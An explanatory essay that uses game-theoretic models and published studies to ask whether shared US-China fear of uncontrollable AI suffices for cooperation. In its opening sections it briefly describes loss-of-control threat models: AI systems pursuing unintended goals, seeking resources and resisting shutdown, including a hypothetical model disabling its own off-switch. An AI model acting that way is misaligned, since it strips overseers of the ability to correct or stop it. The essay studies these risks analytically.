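# Whether mutual fear of uncontrollable AI is enough for the United States and China to cooperate

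## The claim and its terms: fear, cooperation and sufficiency

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and leaders in both countries have suggested that it may become too powerful to manage. Chinese regulators used a safety framework in September 2024 to describe, for the first time, a future in which AI competes with humans for control, and President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026). President Donald Trump has said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and in November 2026 he spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi, according to the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

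The same two governments distrust each other and compete hard over the technology. Some writers nevertheless think that the danger can bring them to agreement. They argue that neither country gains anything from an AI that nobody controls, and that a government can act on its own interest in survival without trusting its rival. Whether this works depends on incentives and on what each side can find out about the other. How sincerely either government holds the fear is a separate question, and one can assume that both hold it and still ask whether they would cooperate.

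*Loss of control* means an outcome in which advanced AI acts against its developers' wishes and people can no longer correct or stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how this might happen. Developers train AI by rewarding it for doing what they want, but they largely cannot tell why it does so. A system may therefore behave well in training while pursuing a goal they never intended. More resources and protection from being switched off would help a system reach almost any goal, so a capable enough system would have reason to seek both, even if it had no hostility towards people.

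The worry is greatest for *superintelligence*, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported, so the phrase in an official statement may not refer to anything so advanced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also points out that losing control would harm both the developer and its rival, and the whole argument for cooperation depends on this shared harm.

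### What counts as mutual fear

People use "mutual fear" for situations that lead to quite different behaviour. Suppose researchers publish good evidence that a type of model under development in both countries can disable its own shutdown mechanism, and the news alarms both governments. If neither knows how the other reacted, each may tighten safeguards at home but will probably keep its programme running, because the other may be unconcerned and continuing with its own.

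If each government learns that the other is alarmed, and that the other knows it is alarmed too, an offer to pause becomes much easier to believe. Without that knowledge, the same offer looks like a trick to make the other side stop. If instead each government trusts its own engineers to fix the fault but doubts the rival's, news of the fault becomes a reason to speed up and build a safe system first, and to keep advanced chips out of the rival's hands.

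*Mutual fear* is best kept for the case in which both governments fear losing control of AI, regardless of whose system causes it. *Common knowledge* is a further condition, which means that each side knows the other is afraid, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Fear of the rival's AI is different, and it was common in 2026. In September, according to The Straits Times, China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. That danger would exist even if the models obeyed their makers perfectly.

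The two kinds of fear can also appear in one document. In an essay that same month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and said that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation, but he also wanted to keep American restrictions on chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry responded to the call for restrictions by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

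Common knowledge is harder to document than fear. Experts from the two countries have met for years in unofficial dialogues, and a participant writing for Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that many on both sides have similar concerns. But their governments may not know or believe what the experts know of each other's worries. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi need only "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries". She is in effect proposing that they make the fear common knowledge, which would be much easier than agreeing on a treaty.

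### What counts as cooperation

Cooperation, too, covers things that make very different demands. The table ranks five forms of it from the least demanding to the most.

| Form of cooperation | What each government gives up | What it needs to know about the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Officials' time and a little secrecy | Almost nothing |
| An incident channel: an agreed line for quick warning of a serious AI incident | Some embarrassment, if the accident is its own | That someone will answer, and that a warning is probably genuine |
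| Rules that cost neither side an advantage | An option it had little wish to use | Little, since a breach would gain the rival little |
| Verified limits | Speed or scale in its most capable AI | Whether the rival is keeping to the limit |
| A joint halt | Its chance of winning the race | Whether the rival has really stopped everywhere |

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the talks include a modest exchange of technical practices and exclude export controls. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). That rule deprives neither side of an advantage, and it was easy to accept because presumably neither leader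 wanted a machine to make that decision in the first place. Trump and Xi have since agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions more generally, though neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Verified limits and a joint halt are much more demanding forms of cooperation. *Verification* is how each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement, and either could gain by cheating on a limit on the most capable AI. The best-known demand for a halt is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it.

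Fear can therefore be enough for a telephone line but not for a halt, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different levels of cooperation in mind. Sacks thinks a formal agreement may be "near impossible" but is still hopeful, because she is hoping for something smaller. Success low in the ranking is also weak evidence about the top, because two governments can open an incident channel while each develops AI as fast as it can.

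Fear is "enough", or a *sufficient* condition, for some form of cooperation if that cooperation follows whenever both governments are afraid, whatever else is true of them. It is a *necessary* condition if the cooperation never happens without it. Fear can also be a *contributing cause*, making agreement more likely in combination with other factors, without being necessary or sufficient. Finding that fear preceded an agreement does not show that fear alone would have produced it, because rivals sometimes limit their weapons to save money or to please voters. Historians still disagree about why Washington and Moscow restricted their missile defences in the 1972 treaty.

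Taken literally, the claim that fear is sufficient is very strong, because a single pair of frightened governments that failed to agree would refute it. A more reasonable version is that fear is enough given what the two countries already have, such as working embassies and intelligence services, and that trust is the one thing they can do without. Most advocates are less precise than either version. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, an essay from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests that a shared instinct for self-preservation may be what "makes cooperation possible". That is a weaker claim than sufficiency, since an agreement can be possible but still unlikely.

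### The argument in five premises

Put together from what its advocates write, the argument for joint restraint runs roughly as follows:

1. Both governments fear loss of control.
2. The fear makes each prefer joint restraint to racing alone.
3. Each expects the other to hold back.
4. Each would see a *breakout*, meaning a secret advance by one party to an agreement on restraint, in time to respond.
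5. Nuclear history shows that fear of this kind produces agreements.

Conclusion: mutual fear is enough for the United States and China to agree on restraint, even without trust.

A government that fears losing control of AI may still not prefer joint restraint, because it may fear subordination to its rival even more. Rendall and colleagues quote the strategists Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

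Each side's expectations depend on its beliefs about the other's preferences and plans, and private fear does little to create those beliefs. Common knowledge of that fear would help. Detecting a breakout in time depends on sensors, inspectors and the speed of AI progress. This is hard because AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Fear might lead a government to admit inspectors it would otherwise refuse, but it cannot make a hidden project visible. Good detection would make the premise about expectations less demanding, because a country that can catch cheating early doesn't need to be as sure of its rival.

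The premise about nuclear history, unlike the rest, serves as evidence that the other conditions have been met together before. How strong that evidence is depends on how closely fear of AI resembles fear of nuclear war.

All five premises could be true without fear being sufficient. If long diplomacy created the expectation of restraint, and good satellites made it possible to detect a breakout, fear would be only one of several causes. The conclusion holds as stated only if fear brings about the other conditions itself or they are already in place.

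Most of those who accept the conclusion attach conditions. Roussel and colleagues argue that a joint moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's self-interest once the perceived cost of losing control is high enough. They add in a footnote that serving a state's interest is necessary for a policy to be feasible but may not be sufficient, since a lack of verification could still block it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two competing firms and think it might carry over to the United States and China. In their model, both firms race when the risk of shared disaster is low, both hold back when it is high, and either can happen in between. Rendall and colleagues conclude that both countries have a "vital interest" in averting a race, but treat verification as an open problem. In China, a contributor to Tsinghua CISS asks for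 "a willingness to engage even in the absence of trust".

Some opponents do not deny the danger. They dispute what fear of it leads governments to do more than whether that fear exists. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the risk of misaligned AI was a reason for the United States to race, because a healthy lead would leave time to spend on safety. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, arguing that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A contributor to the website China-US Focus grants that the two countries share substantial concerns, including loss of control in military AI, but attributes the rarity of practical cooperation on them to mutual suspicion.

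### The vocabulary of games

Much of that dispute takes place in the language of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Roussel and colleagues introduce it with two friends choosing between two coffee shops. Each has a different favourite, and each would rather have company than the better coffee. Say that company is worth 2 points to each of them and the favourite shop 1. A *payoff table* lists what each gets from every pair of choices, with your points first and your friend's second:

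| | Friend goes to your favourite | Friend goes to their own favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **You go to your own favourite** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **You go to your friend's favourite** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Here, meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. If you are both at your favourite, your friend would drop from 2 points to 1 by leaving, and you would drop from 3 to 0. The table isn't enough to choose a shop, because you also need some idea of where your friend is going.

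Now suppose your favourite shop is worth 3 points to you instead of 1, while company is still worth 2. If your friend goes to your favourite, you get 5 points by going there too and 0 by going to the other shop. If your friend goes to the other shop, you get 3 points by going to your favourite and 2 by joining your friend. Your favourite is the better choice in either case, which makes going there a *dominant strategy*. The same holds for your friend, so the only equilibrium left is the one in which you drink your coffee apart. Changing how much the players value one thing has changed the kind of game they are in, and advocates of cooperation hope that fear of losing control can also change the kind of game the AI race is.

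In that race the two choices are *restraint*, holding back the most capable AI, and *racing*, developing it as fast as possible. Four letters stand for a country's payoffs: T when it races alone, C when both hold back, R when both race, and S when it holds back while the rival races. The American payoff comes first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | C, C | S, T |
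| **United States races** | T, S | R, R |

If both countries rank these T, C, R, S from best to worst, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Racing is the dominant strategy, so both end up with R although both would prefer C. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI safety, contains an example about autonomous weapons with this ranking. A state does best by accelerating while its rival honours a limit, and worst by honouring the limit while the rival secretly accelerates.

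In these terms, the argument's second premise is that C is better than T. If that is true, and racing is still the better reply to a rival that races (R is better than S), then racing is no longer dominant. The game is then an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. As in the example of the friends who value company, there are two equilibria: both countries hold back, or both race. Both would prefer to hold back together, but a government that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too.

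## How fear of losing control changes the incentive to race

Fear of losing control can turn the AI race into an assurance game, but only if the fear is strong and about the right thing. A weaker fear, or a fear of something slightly different, creates a different game, and in one such game the more frightened country loses out to the less frightened one.

### Stags, rabbits and a railway

Students of arms races contrasted these games long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis took the assurance game from Rousseau's story of men hunting a stag. If they all stay in place, they trap it and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each man prefers stag to rabbit, so his order of preference is C, T, R, S, and he doesn't want to cheat companions who stay. He may still leave because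 he suspects that someone else is about to. In a prisoner's dilemma he would have a second motive, since he would gain more by cheating a loyal partner than by cooperating.

Planners can overlook joint restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its writer favoured the railway after comparing Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but he left out the case in which neither built. An argument for racing to superintelligence that weighs only an American victory against a Chinese one also leaves out joint restraint.

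Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, so even states that want nothing from each other can end up arming. Jervis calls this the *security dilemma*. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Superintelligence would pose the same problem if a country that built it only to avoid domination could then use it to dominate others.

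Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when C rises, T falls, R gets worse, S becomes easier to bear, or each side grows more confident that the other will cooperate. He thinks the fear of being exploited (a bad S) drives the security dilemma most strongly. For example, a starving hunter will probably go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

Fear of losing control lowers three of these payoffs. T falls because a country that races alone may lose control of its own AI, and R falls because either country may lose control when both race. S also falls, because a country that holds back can still suffer from an accident in its rival's laboratory. The lower T and R favour restraint, but the lower S makes restraint less attractive. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the risks, as a small model can show.

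### Five levels of fear

The numbers in this model are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose that two countries which both hold back stay roughly level, and let that parity be worth 1 to each. A country that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gets V. Its rival, which then has to live under its domination, gets d. Loss of control is a catastrophe worth 0 to both. It happens with probability p1 if one country races and p2 if both do. If both race and avoid it, each has an even chance of winning. The four payoffs are then:

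- C = 1
- T = (1 − p1) × V
- R = (1 − p2) × (V + d)/2
- S = (1 − p1) × d

Fear affects T and R through p1 and p2, the governments' own beliefs about the risks. Suppose winning is worth twice as much as parity (V = 2) and being dominated is worth 0.4 times as much as parity (d = 0.4). If the governments believe that p1 is 0.1 and p2 is 0.2, T is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and R is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The table gives this case and four others.

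| p1 | p2 | T | C | R | S | Order, best to worst | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | T, R, C, S | Both prefer the race to parity |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.36 | T, C, R, S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 | C, T, R, S | Assurance game |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 | T, C, S, R | Chicken |
| 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | C, T, S, R | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

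If neither country feared losing control of AI, each would prefer a race (1.2) to parity (1), so neither would want a treaty even if the other were certain to keep it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calls this ordering *deadlock* and shows how risk can change it. In the game behind that experiment, two players who always develop safely earn 59 in total, and two who always develop unsafely earn 68 if nothing goes wrong. Risk lowers only the unsafe total. Once the risk passes about 13 per cent, both players would do better if both developed safely, although the unsafe choice still earns more in any single round.

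In the second row of the table, a modest fear has made joint restraint worth slightly more than a joint race. Both governments now have a reason to want a treaty, but neither has a reason to keep it, because racing is worth more whatever the rival does. Racing yields 1.8 against 1 for restraint if the rival holds back, and 0.96 against 0.36 if the rival races. Both governments could therefore sincerely call for restraint while racing.

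In the assurance game, a country no longer gains by racing while its rival holds back. It would more likely than not lose control of its own AI, which lowers the payoff from racing alone (T) to 0.9, just below the value of parity. But holding back while the rival races is still the worst outcome, so each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

In the last row, a joint race has a 90 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a government does better to hold back whatever it expects its rival to do. Even if the rival races, holding back is worth 0.18 and racing only 0.12. Neither country therefore needs a treaty or any confidence in the other. This is the only one of the five cases in which fear is strictly sufficient for joint restraint.

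### How much fear is needed, and of what

The points at which one game turns into another follow from the payoffs. Joint restraint beats a joint race when C is greater than R:

1 > (1 − p2) × (V + d)/2, which means p2 > 1 − 2/(V + d).

With V at 2 and d at 0.4, that is about 0.17. Joint restraint beats racing alone when C is greater than T:

1 > (1 − p1) × V, which means p1 > 1 − 1/V.

With these numbers, a 17 per cent risk of disaster in a joint race is enough to make both governments want an agreement. But each would rather keep the agreement than break it only if it sees at least a 50 per cent chance of disaster in racing alone.

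Restraint also requires more fear when winning is worth more. If winning were worth only 1.25 times as much as parity, a 20 per cent risk would remove the temptation to race alone. At four times parity, it would take a 75 per cent risk, and at ten times, 90 per cent. Roussel and colleagues find the same tendency in a more elaborate model, where a pause becomes worthwhile at a lower level of harm from losing control if the winner's advantage is smaller. Telling a government that superintelligence will permanently decide the balance of power therefore raises the amount of fear needed for restraint.

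However, the prize and the danger may grow together. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that AI could give one country a decisive military advantage only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control. If they are right, a higher V comes with a higher p1. Restraint still becomes harder if V rises from 2 to 4 while p1 rises only from 0.55 to 0.7.

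The two thresholds concern different fears. The temptation to break an agreement depends only on p1, so to resist it, a government must fear succeeding alone. Much of the worry about an AI race is that rivalry might make both sides hurry and neglect safety, and this worry raises p2. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, argues that an American lead would leave time for safety. In the model's terms, he believes that p2 is high and p1 is low.

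No increase in that kind of fear produces an assurance game. With p1 held at 0.1, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma as p2 rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and it becomes Chicken when p2 reaches 0.8. Racing alone is worth 1.8 in every case. Changing such a government's mind would require persuading it that a comfortable lead would not make its own AI controllable. Rendall and colleagues criticize his plan partly on other grounds. They doubt that China would let the United States pull ahead without starting a preventive war, or that Washington would use its lead to improve safety.

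The threshold is 0.5 because, in the model, losing control harms a country exactly as much as winning benefits it, one unit either way from parity. A worse catastrophe would lower the threshold. More generally, racing alone stops being attractive when its risk exceeds the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

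Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent. They base this on expert surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale. At 15 per cent, a government would give up the chance to race alone only if it thought the loss from a catastrophe was nearly six times as great as the gain from racing alone. Many people would say the loss from human extinction is far greater than that, but a government concerned mainly with national power may consider extinction little worse than its own defeat.

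The incentive to race also depends on how a government values defeat. If d is 0, domination by the rival is as bad as losing control, and S is 0 however large the risks. Such a government will race against a racing rival as long as it sees any chance of surviving the race. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a country that accepts a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence because holding back would leave a 20 per cent chance of its rival building one. If p1 is above one half, fear can still bring this government to an assurance game, but it can never make it hold back while its rival races.

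### Whether the two risks add up

The fourth and fifth rows of the table require S to be better than R, meaning that giving way to a racing rival is better than racing back. With the values used here, that happens when p2 exceeds 1 − (1 − p1)/3, which is 0.77 if p1 is 0.3 and 0.85 if p1 is 0.55. Whether p2 gets that high depends on how much danger a second racer adds.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) isolates this question with a simpler game. Each of two players decides whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better successor. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of r to both players. If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2r. Both then prefer the race to mutual restraint as long as r is below one half. Between one half and 1 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 1 restraint is the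 dominant strategy. When damage adds up this way, no value of r produces an assurance game, because starting adds r to a player's own expected damage whether or not the other player has started.

Conitzer then supposes that such processes either always end in disaster or never do, so if the rival has already started one, a second adds no danger. A player who abstains then gives up the benefit without reducing the danger. With r at 1.5, the result is a stag hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but each may light them if the neighbour does, since a house that flammable would burn down anyway. They might also start lighting large candles out of habit, if small ones had always been safe and the shops suddenly sold only large ones.

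In the model with V and d, the same assumption means that p2 equals p1. R is then always better than S, because a racer at least has a chance of winning, so restraint never becomes dominant, even at a risk of 99 per cent. Two terrified governments would prefer that both stop, yet each would keep racing if it expected the other to. This applies if the danger comes from something both programmes share, such as a training method that produces hidden goals whoever uses it.

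If the two programmes fail independently of each other, p2 is higher than p1 and the games change at different points. The prisoner's dilemma begins when p1 reaches about 9 per cent, the assurance game at 50 per cent and dominant restraint at 67 per cent. Chicken still does not occur, because with these payoffs it requires a joint race to be much more dangerous than two separate projects. If p1 is 0.3, independent failures would bring p2 only to 0.51, well short of the 0.77 needed for Chicken. Competition could make up the difference if it led both countries to drop precautions they would have taken alone. Rendall and colleagues expect something like this, because they think a race would take time and money away from safety research and make cooperation on it harder.

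### How the calmer side can exploit the other's fear

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. In Jervis's account, the game arises when conflict would be so damaging that both sides rank mutual non-cooperation last. Each still wants to exploit the other, but a player who expects the rival to stand firm has to give way, because mutual non-cooperation is worse than being exploited.

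In the fourth row of the table, joint restraint is worth 1 to each country, but it is not an equilibrium because either could get 1.4 by racing while the other held back. When each country makes a definite choice, the two stable outcomes are those where one races and gets 1.4 while the other holds back and gets 0.28. Confidence that the rival will hold back encourages a country to race, whereas in an assurance game it encourages restraint. A government does better by racing if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is more than one in five.

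If neither country can tell which of them will give way, the result may be worse than either stable outcome. In the one other equilibrium, each holds back with a probability of only 0.2, so both race 64 per cent of the time. Including the cases in which only one races, the total risk of losing control is also about 64 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if one of them reliably gave way.

Unequal fear favours the calmer side. Suppose one government puts the risk at 10 per cent if one side races and 20 per cent if both do, while the other puts it at 30 and 85 per cent, and each knows what the other believes. The calmer government races whatever its rival does. The frightened one expects a payoff of 0.18 if it races too and 0.28 if it holds back, so it holds back. By its own estimates, the calmer government then gets 1.8, nearly double the 0.96 it would have got if its rival had been equally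 calm and both had raced. By the frightened government's estimates, the risk is 30 per cent instead of the 85 per cent of a joint race, although the two governments have not cooperated.

A government in this position therefore has reason to hide its fear. The tactics Jervis lists for winning at Chicken include binding oneself in advance and pretending not to understand the situation. So a government that privately takes loss of control seriously might publicly dismiss it as science fiction. In an assurance game, Jervis would advise nearly the reverse, that a state stress how much it would gain from cooperation and lose from deadlock, so that the other believes it will cooperate. But he warns that if the other side concludes that the state has no choice but to cooperate, that side can threaten to stop cooperating unless it gets more. Charles de Gaulle did this successfully to his partners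 in the Common Market, whose attachment to it gave him leverage.

Samm Sacks's suggestion that Trump and Xi openly acknowledge the risks of AI is therefore good advice if both governments would stick to joint restraint, but riskier if one would exploit the other's alarm.

A greater fear of racing alone is one way out of Chicken, but it makes a joint race stable as well as joint restraint. Suppose p1 is 0.3 and p2 is 0.8, which is also Chicken, and new evidence then convinces both governments that even a lone project would probably go wrong, raising p1 to 0.55. T falls from 1.4 to 0.9, so neither government wants to exploit the other any longer. But S also falls, from 0.28 to 0.18, which puts it below R, still at 0.24. A government that would have given way to a racing rival will now race back.

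### What the model leaves out

Only the order of the four payoffs determines which game the countries are in, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* against relying on anything else in payoff tables of this kind. The exact thresholds above come from invented values of V and d, but the thresholds rise with the prize regardless of the values chosen.

The model treats each country as a single player with one set of interests, but AI companies have their own aims. Roussel and colleagues also point out that a ruling party facing an American presidential election may have short-term reasons to act against the country's long-term interest. A president who fears losing control of AI could still expect to lose more from an announcement that China had pulled ahead.

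The model also lets each player choose only once, between two extremes. In practice, governments can keep developing AI while spending more on safety, which Roussel and colleagues think might be rational in a narrow range of circumstances. Governments can also change course as they learn more. A pause that makes sense early on may stop making sense once further safety work brings less benefit than getting ahead of the rival. The model also assumes that restraint is perfectly safe, which leaves out any third country that might keep developing AI.

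Some scholars of international relations have objected to this approach. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that theorists need better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. In *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, Jervis complained that such work takes preferences as given and doesn't ask how they form or change. This omission is serious for AI because a single alarming accident could change both governments' estimates of the danger within days.

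Finally, the five cases assume that both governments know the two probabilities and agree on them. A small disagreement can be enough to undo restraint, even when both governments regard racing as extremely dangerous. Suppose that both put p2 at 0.7, but one puts p1 at 0.55 and the other at 0.45. The first is in an assurance game and would hold back if the other did. For the second, racing alone is worth 1.1, slightly more than parity, so it races whatever the first does. The first then does better by racing too. Rendall and colleagues describe a related danger, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone.

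## Which game the AI race is: what published models assume and find

Writers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, but less than their titles suggest. A post on the forum LessWrong is titled *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the race for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They find that it is a prisoner's dilemma only if the advantage of getting ahead outweighs the danger of hurrying, and an assurance game otherwise.

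In most published models, joint restraint becomes stable at some level of danger. That level varies with the models' assumptions about what winning is worth, how much danger a lone racer creates and what states want.

### The early models

Older economic models of research races had winners and losers but no shared disaster. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added one in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each competitor decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The chance of disaster depends on how capable the competitors are, how hostile they are to each other and what they know about each other's progress. Knowing too much makes disaster more likely, because competitors then skimp on safety. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) studied how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

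In the 2016 model, a catastrophe could be no worse for a competitor than total defeat. Roussel and colleagues removed that limit and replaced a sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. These changes made an assurance game possible, as well as an outcome in which one state pauses while the other races.

### States that want only to survive

Katzke and Futerman start from the beliefs of those who advocate racing and try to show that these beliefs imply racing would be ruinous. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. They also assume that both states know this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival.

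A rival that understood the stakes would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide such a large project. Even without an attack, the project might produce a system its builders could not control. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country, and an American project could end the democracy it was meant to defend. A state would have to avoid all three dangers to win, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back as long as the other did.

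Their payoff table doesn't quite match this conclusion. Each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, as is usual, a player who cooperates with a defector gets 2 and the defector gets 0. Cooperation would then be dominant, but according to the text, the best reply to a defector is to defect. The table fits the text if the two mixed cells are swapped or if the column player's payoff comes first. In either case, T is 2, C is 10, R is 1 and S is 0, which makes it an assurance game.

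The argument depends heavily on what states want. If they care only about survival, winning is worth no more than safe parity (V is 1 in the five-case example), so any risk from racing alone makes joint restraint better. A government that also wanted the wealth or influence that victory would bring could accept some risk to get them.

Even a state that wants only to survive may race if it doubts that its rival will hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's example, building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. Building then gives the United States a 90 per cent chance of avoiding both loss of control and Chinese domination, compared with 80 per cent for holding back. But if American restraint lowered the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, holding back would be safer.

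Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin with the race as its advocates see it, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. They dispute the order of these payoffs because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else and think that racing adds several separate risks of catastrophe. These include loss of control, preventive war, misuse of an obedient AI by whoever commands it, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems as competing institutions come to rely on them. They allow that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible, partly because a state's own conduct affects what its opponent does.

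Their opponents reply that if researchers need to study the most advanced systems to learn how to control them, slowing down also slows the work that would make AI safe. Restraint would then reduce the danger by less than it seems.

In both papers, fear of war and tyranny is part of the case for restraint. A government that feared only losing control of AI would have less reason to hold back than the states in these papers.

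### What getting ahead is worth

Abraham and colleagues put an explicit value on winning. In their model, two identical countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a careful programme or an accelerated one without seeing the other's choice, though both know all the payoffs. Exactly one country will succeed; it gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the added danger of misuse, war and loss of control.

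Countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first. A careful country facing an accelerated one has a smaller chance, x. The four payoffs are:

- C = (A + B)/2
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = (A + B)/2 − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Accelerating alone is better than joint care if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Suppose being first is worth 10 (A), being second is worth 2 (B) and x is one quarter. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth 2 points. If c is 1, the payoffs are 7 for accelerating alone (T), 6 for joint care (C), 5 for both accelerating (R) and 3 for taking care alone (S), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, T falls to 5 while C stays at 6, and the game becomes an assurance game.

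However large c becomes, a country whose rival accelerates still does better by accelerating too, as in Conitzer's stag hunt, because the model assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Fear can therefore make joint restraint stable in this model, but it can never be enough on its own. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a different assumption about the second racer would change the game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, extends a model of the race to include accumulating risks and likewise finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

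Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may not arrive for many rounds and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. If each country keeps the same strategy throughout, it can be stable for both to develop AI carefully, even where the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma. But this holds only if a careful country earns more before AGI arrives than it would by accelerating while the other stays careful. That seems doubtful, since faster development would normally bring better products to market sooner.

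Roussel and colleagues' model has a similar structure, but the danger comes only from the state that wins. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused for safety. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 minus the *winner's advantage*, which is 1 if the winner takes everything. The loss from a catastrophe is measured on the same scale, so a loss of 2 is twice the benefit of a safe win. *Technological uncertainty* determines how far chance can overturn a lead.

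For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these results:

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Both race if the cost of catastrophe is below | Both pause if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in an assurance game. With low uncertainty and everything at stake, that range is wide, and a government that considers catastrophe eight times as bad as victory is good could still race if it expected its rival to. More uncertainty narrows and lowers the range because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning. Racing against a state that pauses raises that chance from 50 to 82 per cent when uncertainty is 0.1, but only to 68 per cent when it is 0.2.

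The results also depend on the 15 per cent figure, which Roussel and colleagues use for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by neglecting safety. If it were 5 per cent, a state would need to put the loss from a catastrophe at 2.9 or more, rather than 1.6, to keep to a joint pause.

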